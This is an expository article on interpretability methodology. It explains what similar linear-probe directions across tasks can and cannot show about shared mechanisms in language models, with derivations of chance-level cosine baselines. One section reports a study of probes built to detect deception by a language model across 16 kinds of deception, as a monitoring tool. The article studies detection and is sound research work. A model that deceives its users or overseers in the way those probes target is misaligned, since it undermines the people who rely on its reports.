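# What similar probe directions across tasks can and cannot show about shared mechanisms

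## What is inferred from similar probe directions, and what would count as a shared mechanism?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to a neural network's internal activity to test whether it carries information about a property of the input, such as whether a statement is true. Each probe has a direction in the network's space of internal states, along which it separates the two classes of input. Researchers often fit a separate probe for each of several tasks, find that the directions are similar, and infer that the tasks share something inside the network. Some describe what is shared as a direction and others as a mechanism, but these are very different claims.

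Probing is about a decade old. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) places its heyday between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tested whether a classifier could extract syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length from a layer's activations. The classifier usually could, but Barez, Wu and colleagues think that drawing conclusions from this success still requires care.

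### Directions in the residual stream

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector of numbers for each. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It starts as an embedding of the token, and every layer adds its output to it. Simplifying the notation of *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), the vector r at a given token changes from layer ℓ to the next by

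r(ℓ+1) = r(ℓ) + Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ).

The two added terms come from the two kinds of component in a layer. Attention heads move information between tokens by reading from the residual stream at one token and writing to it at another. MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, small networks of neurons) work on each token separately. Both read through a linear projection, which takes weighted sums of the entries in the residual stream vector, and write by adding a vector to the stream. A component that adds a signal along some direction is a writer of that direction, and a later component whose output depends on the signal is a reader of that direction.

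The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, while a single head often works in a subspace of 64 or 128 dimensions, so heads can easily write to separate subspaces and never interact. No single coordinate of the stream is special because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, the model would behave the same if the whole space were rotated along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it. This is a good reason to look for directions rather than individual coordinates.

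To fit a probe, a researcher records the activations h at one layer for two classes of input, such as true and false statements. The simplest probe direction is the difference-in-means direction, which is the mean activation of one class minus the mean activation of the other. Logistic regression instead fits weights w and an offset b so that σ(w·h + b) is close to the correct labels, where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and uses w as the probe direction. This method also accounts for how the activations scatter around the class means, and gives less weight to noisy directions.

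Cosine similarity compares two such directions u and v. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

and runs from −1 (opposite) through 0 (at right angles) to 1 (the same direction).

An invented example in three dimensions shows the arithmetic. Suppose true statements about cities have the mean activation (2, 1, 3) and false ones (0, 0, 1). The difference between the means gives the cities direction, (2, 1, 2), which has length 3. For statements about sums, suppose the means are (1, 4, 2) for true and (0, 2, 0) for false, which gives the direction (1, 2, 2), also of length 3. The dot product of the two directions is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, so their cosine is 8/9, or about 0.89, and the angle between them is about 27 degrees. If the direction for statements about grammar is (2, −2, −1), its cosine is 0 with the cities direction and about −0.44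 with the sums direction.

These values matter for transfer, which is how well a probe fitted on one task performs on another. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) considers a probe trained to tell squares from circles among red objects and then tested on blue ones. It proves that the probe transfers to the extent that the two difference-in-means directions align: fully at a cosine of 1, not at all at 0, and with the classes swapped below 0. In the invented example, the cities probe separates true and false sums by 2.67 out of a possible 3, but gives true and false grammar statements the same score. The sums probe ranks false grammar statements above true ones.

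The cosine between two probe directions also depends on the method used to find them. Suppose the activations in every class have independent Gaussian scatter along the three axes, with variance 1 on the first two and 4 on the third. Logistic regression with plenty of data and little regularisation then in effect divides each entry of the mean difference by the variance on that axis (a standard derivation). The cities and sums directions become (2, 1, 0.5) and (1, 2, 0.5). Their cosine is 0.81, compared with 0.89 for the mean differences, even though the model is the same.

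### Two examples from 2026

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, note that researchers often compare probes by cosine. Sometimes they do this to check the probes. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026), for example, compares probes for the same visual concept, which should have similar weights if they have found the concept. The two probes for orientation reached a cosine of at most 0.20, though the paper cautions that its datasets are only proxies for the concepts. More often, researchers report a high cosine as a finding and then interpret it.

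In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026) wanted a detector that keeps working on unfamiliar kinds of text. They took 16 subsets from four benchmarks, which differ in domain, language, generating model or writing task, and ran the texts through the language model Llama-3-8B. At each layer, they reduced the last token's activation from 4,096 dimensions to the 100 directions along which activations vary most, then fitted a logistic regression. They scored each text by averaging the regressions' outputs over layers. They tested each subset with probes trained separately on the three other subsets of the same benchmark and averaged the results. The mean AUC, which is the chance that the detector ranks a random machine text above a random human one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.81 to 0.99 across subsets.

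To explain why the probes transfer so well, Quaremba and colleagues computed the cosines between the probe directions of all 16 subsets at layer 16. They found high similarity within benchmarks and moderate similarity across them, and took this as a sign of a shared latent direction for "machineness". The lines joining the human and machine class means are also roughly parallel across the domains of one benchmark. They describe a direction rather than a mechanism, state that the results do not establish a universal direction, and leave its causal role to future work.

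Still, given the geometry above, aligned directions and good transfer are nearly equivalent, so the cosine explains less here than it seems to. The study gives solid evidence that a classifier can detect a common signal, at least within each benchmark. It doesn't establish what the signal is or whether Llama uses it.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) used stronger wording in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. To build each of their probes for deception by a language model, they gave the model the same factual statements under an honest and a dishonest instruction, then trained a logistic regression on the activations to tell the two apart. They wrote 16 pairs of instructions for 16 kinds of deception, from white lies to forgery, and seven control pairs for behaviours such as joking or role play. They ran the probes over their evaluation data on Gemma 2 9B and grouped them by how strongly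 their scores correlated. Six probes (evasion, exaggeration, false alarm, forgery, trick and white lie) correlated with one another at 0.84 or more. From such clusters they concluded that many of the differently worded instructions "detect the same underlying mechanisms in the model's activation space".

The paper's main finding points toward variety instead. The best single probe raised the mean AUC over ten deception datasets only from 0.689 to 0.721, whereas picking the best of the 16 kinds of probe for each dataset, with hindsight, gave 0.797. The paper therefore advises organisations to choose probes that fit the deception they fear. It also lists as an open question the search for stronger causal evidence that could separate a general deceptive intent from its particular kinds.

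Natarajan and colleagues correlated scores, not weights, and the two can come apart. A short derivation shows how they relate. If two probes give the raw scores w₁·h and w₂·h, and the activations in the test data have covariance Σ, the correlation between the scores is

w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂).

The correlation between two probes' scores is a cosine that weights each direction by how much the test data vary along it, which Ying and colleagues call Mahalanobis cosine similarity. It can be large when the ordinary cosine is zero. In an invented example, the weights (1, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, 1) are at right angles, but if the activations vary independently with variances 1, 1 and 9, the scores correlate at 0.8 because both mostly follow the third axis. High correlations therefore show that probes rank the same responses alike, which matters a good deal for building a monitor, but they do not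 show that the probes have similar directions. The control probes also correlated with one another at 0.47 to 0.84, while two of the deception clusters had internal correlations of 0.53 and 0.59, so correlations of that size evidently do not require a shared deceptive mechanism.

### The steps from a cosine to a mechanism

Several separate claims lie between "these directions are similar" and "the model does both tasks in the same way", and different experiments are relevant to each.

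| Step | Claim | Evidence that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The cosine is above chance | A null baseline: the cosines to expect if a stated kind of sharing were absent |
| 2 | The concept causes the similarity, and not the datasets | Data in which topic, format and wording vary independently of the concept |
| 3 | The model uses the direction | Ablation or patching along the direction, compared with control directions |
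| 4 | The same components write it | Ablation or patching of earlier components, on each task |
| 5 | The same components read it | Patching of the signal into particular later components, on each task |
| 6 | The same algorithm runs | Tests of what each component computes and how the parts depend on one another |

A cosine alone is not enough for step 1, because real activations spread unevenly across directions and the chance level may not be zero. Probe transfer shows that a direction separates the classes in a second dataset, which helps with the first two steps but not the other four.

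Step 2 is easy to underrate. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) warn in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, a review spanning neuroscience, cognitive science and machine learning, that correlated features in natural data can make two systems look more alike than they are. Shape and texture are correlated in photographs, so a system that relies on shape may seem to agree with one that relies on texture. The machine-text probes could face a similar problem. One of the rival detectors that Quaremba and colleagues tested relies on the observation that people make more grammatical errors than language models. If that held in most of the 16 subsets, the probes could align because they all detect correct grammar, and they would then mistake careful human writing for machine text.

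Steps 3 to 6 need interventions. Ablation removes a component, or the part of an activation that lies along a direction, or replaces it with a neutral value such as an average. If the model's behaviour then changes more than it does after a comparable ablation elsewhere, that behaviour depended on what was ablated. Patching runs the model on two inputs and copies an activation from the first run into the second. If the output moves towards the first input's answer, the copied activation carried something the answer depends on.

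Step 3 can fail even for an excellent probe. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studies a network that solves puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes. Linear probes could decode many task variables from its internal states, yet ablating the probe directions had about as much effect as ablating random ones, and far less than intervening on the whole state. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites an earlier, similar result for language models: the damage to behaviour from removing the information a probe had found did not correlate with how well the probe had performed. Two tasks can therefore have almost identical probe directions even if the model uses those directions for neither task.

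The usual unit of analysis for the steps after that is the circuit. *CircuitKIT* (2026) defines it as the part of a model's network of components that is causally responsible for a specific behaviour. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), the nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, and an edge means that one component reads another's output. The paper uses "circuit" as a working term for a sparse set of nodes and edges that recovers much of the full model's performance on a task. The choice of replacement value in an ablation can change which circuit is found.

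The components that write a signal and those that read it need to be checked separately, because a shared direction doesn't establish that either are the same across tasks. One attention head could write a truth signal for statements about cities, and a different head could write one for sums along the same direction. Later components might use the signal to answer "yes" on one task and not use it on the other. *Use and usability* (2026), a study of what scientists mean by "representation", makes the general point that a decodable state may have no causal effect, or that later stages may interpret it in a way that conflicts with its supposed role.

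Even a full list of shared components falls short of step 6. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between finding that a component matters, explaining what it does, and explaining how the components depend on one another. An ablation can establish only that a component matters, and even there it can mislead. Later components sometimes compensate for an ablated attention head, so the measured effect mixes the head's contribution with the rest of the model's response.

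### Four strengths of "shared mechanism"

The phrase "shared mechanism" can stand for any of four claims, which call for different evidence.

1. *Same readable information.* A classifier can use one direction to separate the classes on both tasks. Steps 1 and 2 establish this.
2. *Same causally used direction.* Changing the activation along one direction changes the model's behaviour on both tasks as the concept predicts, and more than changes along control directions do. This adds step 3.
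3. *Same writers and readers.* The same components put the signal there on both tasks, and the same later components respond to it. This adds steps 4 and 5.
4. *Same algorithm.* The model carries out the same operations in the same order on both tasks, with intermediate results that play the same roles. This is step 6.

Both 2026 studies support a claim of the first strength. Quaremba and colleagues claim little more than that. Natarajan and colleagues use language that suggests a claim of the third or fourth strength, but correlated scores are the wrong kind of evidence for either.

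Research on circuits gives an example of how to test the stronger claims. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium without using probes. In one, the model reads about two people and must complete a sentence in which one gives something to the other. In the other, it reads a list of coloured objects and must name the colour of one of them. The researchers patched attention heads, working backwards from the output, to find which ones mattered. On both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word, and the result guides "mover" heads, which copy the answer from earlier in the text. Of the 32 most important heads, 25 (78 percent) served both tasks.

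The rest of the circuit differed between the tasks. On the sentence task, "inhibition" heads make the mover heads ignore one of the names, while on the colour task, "content gatherer" heads direct the movers' attention. The tasks therefore share many of the heads that read this information but differ in some of the heads that write it, so the algorithms are similar but not identical. Merullo and colleagues then adjusted four heads to make the colour circuit behave more like the sentence circuit. Accuracy on colours rose from 49.6 to 93.7 percent, and the later heads responded as expected from the sentence circuit. This is evidence about what the heads do as well as which heads are shared, and cosine similarity could not have provided it.

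The four strengths are not quite ordered so that each implies the ones before it. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five language models, varying only how common the copied tokens were. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different edges, but the edges peculiar to one group also worked for the others, and a core that most groups shared kept at least 99 percent of circuit performance in all but the smallest model. The same algorithm can thus appear in circuits with different edges. Computations can also share components without sharing directions. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* reports transformers in which the same attention circuits serve several independent variables, although the model represents these variables in orthogonal directions.

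## How high a cosine arises without any shared concept?

A cosine of 0.3 between two probe directions can be strong evidence that they are related or no evidence, depending on how large a cosine arises by chance. The simplest baseline is a pair of random directions, each equally likely to point anywhere. If u is a fixed unit vector and v is a random one, their cosine is v's coordinate along u. By symmetry, this coordinate has mean 0, and the squares of v's d coordinates all have the same average. Those squares add up to 1, so each averages 1/d, and the cosine has standard deviation 1/√d. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.016, so even a cosine of 0.05 is more than three standard deviations from zero.

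Recent papers use this isotropic baseline, meaning one that is the same in every direction. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) studied models that produce text and images with the same weights. They built steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its output, by averaging the differences between paired inputs such as happy and sad sentences. They built one set from text and another from images, then compared the two. In two of the three models, 30 of the 42 combinations of concept and layer range had a cosine more than two standard deviations above the random baseline, a threshold of only 0.03.

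The isotropic baseline is too easy to beat because activations do not fill the space evenly. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that adjacent layers of Llama 3.1 8B often write partly opposite vectors to the residual stream. Under the isotropic baseline, a cosine below −0.1 is a six-sigma event, or about one in a billion. When they instead drew pairs independently from the vectors the two layers actually write, a typical case was roughly a three-sigma event, or about one in 700. Their finding passes this stricter test too, but an effect half that size would have easily passed the first test and failed the second.

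### A common offset and a few wide directions

Anisotropy, the uneven spread of activations, can take two forms. The activations may share an offset that puts them all far from the origin. They may also vary much more along a few directions than along the rest. The offset makes raw activations point in similar directions but cancels in a difference of means, while the high-variance directions affect both.

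Write each activation as h = m + x, where m is the average over all inputs and x is one input's deviation from it. In a space with many directions, the deviations of two unrelated inputs are nearly at right angles, so the cosine between their activations is roughly

|m|² / (|m|² + tr Σ).

Here tr Σ, the sum of the diagonal entries of the covariance Σ, is the total variance of the activations. If the squared length of the offset is three times this variance, the activations for two unrelated inputs have a cosine of 0.75.

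Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured the average cosine between the activations of randomly chosen words in three early language models. In GPT-2, it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh described the activations as lying in a narrow cone, and subtracted the average for random words from the similarities the paper reports.

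*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) traced the cone to a few coordinates, which it called rogue dimensions. In two layers of the model XLNet, one coordinate out of 768 contributed about 99 percent of the average cosine between random words. In the last layer, the top coordinate had an average value of 180, while the others averaged close to zero. Rogue dimensions also determined which words looked similar. After Timkey and van Schijndel removed one coordinate from layer 11 of BERT, the new cosines explained less than 5 percent of the variance in the old ones. But when they set individual coordinates to zero, the coordinates that dominated the cosine did not dominate the models' predictions to the same degree. A high cosine may therefore reflect directions that the model hardly uses.

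Rogue dimensions have means far from zero and unusually high variance, and the average cosine between random pairs of vectors doesn't separate these two properties. For this reason, Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021) object in *IsoScore* to using the average cosine as a measure of isotropy. Isotropy in the strict sense depends only on the covariance, which doesn't change when the mean is subtracted. But subtracting the mean brings the average cosine near zero, even if one direction carries most of the variance.

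The offset is still large in models measured in 2026. In the middle layers of one model that Zeng and colleagues studied, two random activations had a cosine of about 0.75 if both came from text or both from images, and 0.65 if one came from each. In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) compared 1,500 pairs of sentences in two small models. The average cosine was above 0.99 in Mamba-130M, which is not a transformer, and 0.98 or more in RoBERTa-base. Anisotropy varies widely between models. In *Kronecker Embeddings*, Shravan (2026) compared the input embeddings of six language models and found GPT-OSS-120B about 60 times as anisotropic as the next most anisotropic model.

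*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses two measures of the offset. One is the average cosine over many random pairs of activations, and the other is the length of the mean activation divided by the mean length of the activations. It follows from these definitions that if all activations have about the same length, the average cosine is the square of this ratio, so a cosine of 0.75 corresponds to a ratio of 0.87.

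A mean shared by all activations does not affect a difference-in-means direction. If m is that mean and x₁ and x₀ are the average deviations of two classes from it, the direction is (m + x₁) − (m + x₀) = x₁ − x₀. Zeng and colleagues centred their activations to remove the mean before comparing them, which did not change their steering vectors. A cosine of 0.75 between random activations is therefore not in itself a reason to distrust a cosine of 0.75 between two difference-in-means directions, though it would be a reason to distrust one between class means.

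High-variance directions remain after one mean is subtracted from another. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026), a paper on measuring bias in word embeddings, explains that these directions dominate the cosine whenever the variance is unequal. Vectors can then look more similar than their meanings warrant, while real differences along low-variance directions are obscured. For probes, the error in an estimated class mean is largest where activations vary most, so two directions that consist only of error will lie mostly along the same few axes.

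### The chance cosine between difference-in-means directions

A derivation gives the size of this effect. Suppose that the labels on two tasks have nothing to do with the activations, and that each task has its own random sample of prompts. On the first task, the difference u between the means of n₁ and n₀ activations is a random vector with mean zero and covariance cΣ, where c = 1/n₁ + 1/n₀. On the second task, the difference v has covariance c′Σ. The dot product u · v averages zero, and its square averages c c′ tr(Σ²). The squared lengths of u and v average c tr Σ and c′ tr Σ. The typical size of the cosine is therefore about

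√(c c′ tr(Σ²)) / √(c tr Σ · c′ tr Σ) = √tr(Σ²) / tr Σ = 1/√D,

where D = (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²).

D is the participation ratio, a common measure of effective dimension. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) describes it as the number of equally active dimensions that would reproduce the same pattern of variance. It equals d when all directions have the same variance, which gives the isotropic baseline, and 1 when all activations lie along one line. With an effective dimension of 50, the typical chance cosine is 0.14, nine times the isotropic figure for 4,096 dimensions.

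The sample sizes appear only in c and c′, which cancel, so using more prompts shortens both noise vectors but does not make them more perpendicular.

A few wide directions are enough to raise the chance level. In an invented example, 20 of 4,096 directions (less than half a percent) have variance 400 and the others have variance 1. Then tr Σ is 12,076, tr(Σ²) is about 3.2 million, and D is about 46, so the typical chance cosine is 0.15.

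Oskin's measurements suggest that real models can be at least this uneven. Oskin trained several 12-layer transformers with a 768-dimensional residual stream. The participation ratio fell to roughly ten in the middle layers and rose to seventy or more at the last layer. For these values, the formula gives typical chance cosines of about 0.32 in the middle and at most 0.12 at the end, compared with 0.036 for the isotropic baseline. These are small models, and the formula is only approximate when D is as low as ten. The effective dimension also depends on the prompts, and prompts written from one template may vary in fewer ways than ordinary text. A researcher should therefore measure D on the probe's own data, at the layer and token where the probe is applied.

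If the two tasks have different covariances, Σ₁ and Σ₂, the same derivation gives a typical cosine of √(tr(Σ₁Σ₂) / (tr Σ₁ · tr Σ₂)), which is small if the two sets of activations vary along different directions. Zeng and colleagues compare text and images, and report cosines between 0.14 and 0.60 for five of their eight concepts in one model. If the paired differences in both modalities varied along the same 50 or so directions, a threshold of two standard deviations would be 0.28, and the lowest of those cosines would fall below it. If they varied along separate directions, a threshold of 0.03 could be about right.

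When the labels track something real, each estimated direction is the true difference plus an error. If the two tasks use separate prompts, their errors are mostly unrelated, so noise lowers the cosine instead of raising it. More data reduces this effect because it shrinks the errors but not the true differences. A researcher can estimate how high the cosine could be by fitting the same direction on two separate halves of the data and comparing the results. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) did this with emotion directions in a speech model, using recordings of ten speakers. The anger direction fitted on five speakers had a cosine of only 0.65 with the one fitted on the other five. By that measure, a cosine of 0.6 between two different emotions is close to the maximum for this data.

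### Why logistic regression has a different chance level

When activations are correlated across axes, the division by variances described earlier becomes multiplication by the inverse covariance Σ⁻¹. This turns noise with covariance cΣ into noise with covariance c Σ⁻¹ΣΣ⁻¹ = cΣ⁻¹. Under the same assumptions as before, the typical chance cosine is 1/√D′, where D′ is the participation ratio of Σ⁻¹ instead of Σ. The wide directions now contribute little and the narrow ones dominate. In the invented example, D′ is about 4,076 and the chance cosine is back to 0.016, compared with 0.15 for the other method on the same activations.

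This doesn't make logistic regression safe in general. If the activations hardly vary along some directions, the inverse magnifies the noise there, and D′ can be small as well. Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, limits the problem. With a quadratic penalty of strength λ, a direction with variance s contributes noise approximately in proportion to s/(s + λ)². When λ is much larger than every variance, this is proportional to s, and the probe has the same chance level as a difference in means. When λ is very small, it is proportional to 1/s. In between, directions with variance near λ contribute most. With fewer prompts than dimensions, the sample covariance has no inverse, and the penalty strongly affects where the weights point. In that case, refitting the probes on shuffled labels with the same settings is better than relying on a formula.

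Reducing the activations to fewer dimensions before fitting also raises the chance level. If the noise in two probes comes from the same distribution within 100 directions, their typical chance cosine is at least 1/√100 = 0.1, however wide the model is. The study of machine-generated text discussed above reduced its activations to 100 directions. If its probes shared those directions, cosines near 0.1 between them would be little evidence of a shared concept, though high ones could still be informative.

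### Two sets of labels on the same prompts

Everything so far assumes separate prompts. A much higher chance level arises when a researcher labels one set of prompts in two ways, for example by whether each statement is true and by whether its tone is positive. Suppose there are N prompts with labels aᵢ and bᵢ, each equal to +1 or −1, and half the labels in each set are positive. The two directions are

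u = (2/N)(a₁h₁ + … + a_N h_N) and v = (2/N)(b₁h₁ + … + b_N h_N).

Suppose the activations are unrelated to either label. Each prompt's noise then enters both directions, u and v, with the same sign where the labels agree and opposite signs where they disagree. If r is the correlation between the two sets of labels, u · v averages (4/N) r tr Σ and the squared length of each vector averages (4/N) tr Σ, so the cosine is near r.

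If the two tasks' labels agree on 75 percent of the prompts, their correlation r is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and noise alone gives a cosine of about 0.5. This can happen even if the model represents neither property, and adding prompts does not lower the cosine.

A shared comparison class has a similar effect. Suppose a researcher finds directions for two concepts by subtracting the mean of the same neutral set from the mean of each concept's prompts, and all three sets have the same number of prompts. The error in the neutral mean enters both directions. If the directions contain only noise, this shared error makes up half of each one's expected squared length, so their cosine is again about 0.5.

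Shuffling the labels reveals this only if both sets are shuffled together. If the researcher permutes the two sets independently, their agreement falls to about 50 percent and the shuffled cosines centre on zero, so an observed cosine of 0.5 looks highly significant. If the researcher instead applies one permutation to both sets, so that each prompt receives another prompt's pair of labels, the agreement stays at 75 percent, as in the actual study, and the shuffled cosines centre on 0.5, which is the correct chance level.

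*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* found that emotion directions in the speech model were considerably more similar when they were all built from the same ten speakers than when the two directions being compared came from different speakers. The paper attributes roughly a third of the apparent similarity to shared speaker identity. That estimate may be somewhat high, because the directions from separate speakers were also built from half as many voices, and the extra error would lower their cosines even if speaker identity had no effect.

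Once a researcher has decided what to permute, the test itself is simple. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, set out the general procedure for comparing the representations of two networks. They recompute the similarity after each of K random permutations and take

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the observed one) / (K + 1).

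With 999 permutations, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. The procedure assumes exchangeability, meaning that if there were no relationship, every reordering of the data would be equally likely. Grouped prompts, such as several recordings by one speaker, can break this assumption unless the permutation scheme accounts for the groups.

Gröger and colleagues also warn against reporting the best of many layers without adjusting for the search. The expected maximum of M chance scores can grow in proportion to √(log M), so deeper networks can look more alike only because they have more layers to compare. The same holds for probes. If chance cosines were independent across 32 layers, with a standard deviation of 0.14 at each, the highest would typically be near 0.3. Correlation between neighbouring layers lowers this figure. A researcher can account for both the search and the correlation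 by taking the maximum over layers in each shuffle and comparing the observed maximum with those values.

### Choosing among the baselines

The baselines differ in how much of the original study they keep.

| Baseline | How to compute it | What it holds fixed | Explanation that a higher cosine makes unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | Draw d independent normal numbers and scale the vector to length 1 | The number of dimensions | The directions are unrelated to each other and to the model's activations |
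| Top principal components | Draw a random combination of the k directions of greatest variance | The dominant subspace, with equal weight on its k directions | The directions merely lie in the same dominant subspace |
| Covariance-matched | Draw a vector from a normal distribution with covariance Σ | The whole pattern of variance | Both directions are noise in class means, from separate prompts |
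| Labels shuffled independently | Permute each task's labels separately and refit both probes | The prompts, class sizes and fitting method | Both probes fitted noise, and the labels agree no more than by chance |
| Labels shuffled jointly | Apply one permutation to both sets of labels and refit both probes | All of the above and the agreement between the labels | Both probes fitted noise on shared prompts |
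| Sign-randomised | Flip the sign of each pair's difference at random, then average | The pairs and the line along which each pair differs | The members of each pair differ in no consistent direction |

For difference-in-means directions computed from separate prompts, the covariance-matched baseline and the independent shuffle should give nearly the same result, because averages over many prompts are close to normally distributed. The shuffle is the better choice for any method with its own settings, because the shuffled labels go through the same fitting procedure as the real ones.

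*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows that the choice between a random direction and one fitted to scrambled labels as a control can matter, although it compares the effects of interventions and not cosines. The experiment gave language models multiple-choice questions with a sentence that attributed a wrong answer to an expert, then asked them to explain their choice. In one model, a direction fitted to predict which answer the sentence named had a larger effect on the explanation than a random direction with matched geometry, with all three random seeds. But a direction fitted the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect, so using only the random direction as a control would have made the result look specific to the expert's answer.

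Whether the principal-component baseline is appropriate depends heavily on whether the task uses the directions of greatest variance. Two random directions within the same k dimensions have a typical cosine of 1/√k, or 0.35 for k = 8. That is a sensible baseline for probes that lie in the top k principal components, but many may not. In *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how well a nearest-neighbor classifier based on cosine could tell which of 30 personas a chat model was playing from its activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.77 in the full space, 0.91 in ten directions taken from a trained probe, and 0.75 in the ten directions of greatest variance. The other two models they tested showed the same pattern. The advantage of the probe's directions largely disappeared for the sentiment of single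 sentences, so researchers have to check which directions matter for each task.

### A baseline that can be too hard to beat

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) found in *SteerCheck* that sign-randomised directions can be close copies of the direction under test, even though they seem like the fairest comparison for paired data because they come from the same pairs. They studied a steering vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less inclined to agree with a mistaken user. They built it from 128 pairs of prompts at layer 28, then drew 320 directions from each of three baselines and measured their cosines with the original vector.

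| Baseline | Standard deviation of the cosine | Share of cosines at or above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0.014 | 0% |
| Top eight principal components | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomised | 0.577 | 25.3% |

The steering vector changed the model's answers more than any of the isotropic or principal-component directions did. Four of the sign-randomised directions had a larger effect, so the vector failed the significance test that the researchers had fixed in advance. All four were close to the vector itself, with cosines above 0.80.

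Luo and colleagues explain why. Call the difference within pair i dᵢ, and let u be the unit vector along the average difference. After random sign flips, the component of the new average along u has typical size rms(dᵢ · u)/√n, where rms is the root mean square over pairs and n is their number. The total length of the new average is about rms(|dᵢ|)/√n. The factor √n cancels, and the cosine with the original direction has a standard deviation of about

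A = rms(dᵢ · u) / rms(|dᵢ|).

A measures how much of a typical pair's difference lies along the average difference. Flipping signs makes the randomised directions average to zero, but each still tends to lie near the same line. For the tested vector, A was 0.606, close to the measured 0.577. Luo and colleagues repeated the calculation for 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, and the simulated standard deviations ranged from 0.440 to 0.921. Using more pairs does not reduce these standard deviations. The 21 cases come from only two related series of Qwen models, so other model families may differ.

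The same derivation extends to cosines between tasks. Suppose two tasks have the same true direction and A is 0.9 on both. If the signs on each task flip independently, the two randomised directions typically have a cosine of about ±0.81 (0.9 × 0.9). An observed cosine of 0.95 would then hardly stand out, even though the true directions are identical. This baseline can therefore be too strict to detect a real similarity, whereas the isotropic baseline is too lenient.

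The p-value from sign randomisation remains correct if the two members of each pair are exchangeable, and Luo and colleagues do not conclude that the method is invalid. But failure to reach significance is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test compares the direction with others much like it. They recommend reporting A and the distribution of cosines between the baseline directions and the observed one. Later in the study, they gave exactly eight of every 16 pairs a positive sign and the other eight a negative one. Balancing the signs cancels whatever part of the difference is identical in all pairs, which is the main source of the problem, but some alignment can remain if its strength varies between pairs.

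Shuffled labels have a milder form of the same weakness. The covariance of all of a task's activations includes the real difference between its classes, so if that difference accounts for much of the variance, directions fitted to shuffled labels will tend to lie along it too. Subtracting each class's mean before the shuffle leaves only the noise within classes, which the derivation of 1/√D concerned.

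### Comparing whole subspaces

Researchers sometimes compare sets of directions rather than single directions. Shu (2026) did this for GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B in *Shared Relations, Specific Choices*. The models read statements such as "Lina is red" and "Niko is blue", and then a question about one of the two people. Shu varied the two colours independently and recorded how the output of a middle attention layer changed with each. After removing the part that depended on the combination of colours, Shu found the 16 directions that best captured the effect of each person's colour and measured how much the two 16-dimensional subspaces overlapped. For comparison, Shu computed the same overlap between subspaces drawn independently from the covariance of activations on natural text.

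The last column below gives the overlap that two isotropic subspaces of this size would have, which is 16/d under the usual definition.

| Model | Overlap between the two factors | Natural-covariance baseline | Isotropic baseline (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 58.1% | 11.0% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 59.2% | 15.3% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.5% | 10.4% | 0.8% |

The overlap in Qwen2.5-1.5B is 57 times chance under the isotropic baseline and four times chance under the natural-covariance baseline. Even under the second baseline, it remains well above chance in all three models, so uneven variance in natural text does not account for it. But both factors belong to a single task, and the prompts all follow short templates that the natural-text baseline does not reproduce. Some of the excess could therefore reflect the prompts' common form. Applying the result to two separate tasks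 would also require a baseline from those tasks' own prompts.

### Real contrasts with nothing in common

A cosine can exceed all of these baselines without reflecting a shared concept. The baselines give the cosines to expect if the directions are random or the labels are arbitrary, but most labels that researchers choose are not arbitrary. The model represents true statements differently from false ones, and polite statements differently from rude ones. If the cosine between the directions for two such contrasts is far above the noise level, the directions have something in common, but it could be a property that many contrasts involve, such as how strongly or how unusually a sentence is worded.

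The emotion directions show how large such a similarity can be. When the two directions came from different speakers, anger had a cosine of 0.60 with surprise and 0.65 with itself, while happiness had a cosine of 0.59 with surprise and 0.60 with itself. Noise is an unlikely explanation, since sadness was much less similar to every other emotion. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* describes the emotions that resemble one another as high in arousal, and arousal may be most of what their directions encode. A researcher who had measured only anger and surprise could have found a cosine above any shuffled baseline and concluded that the model has one mechanism for both. Finding out how similar two real contrasts are when they share no concept requires measuring the cosines among many unrelated concepts in the same model.

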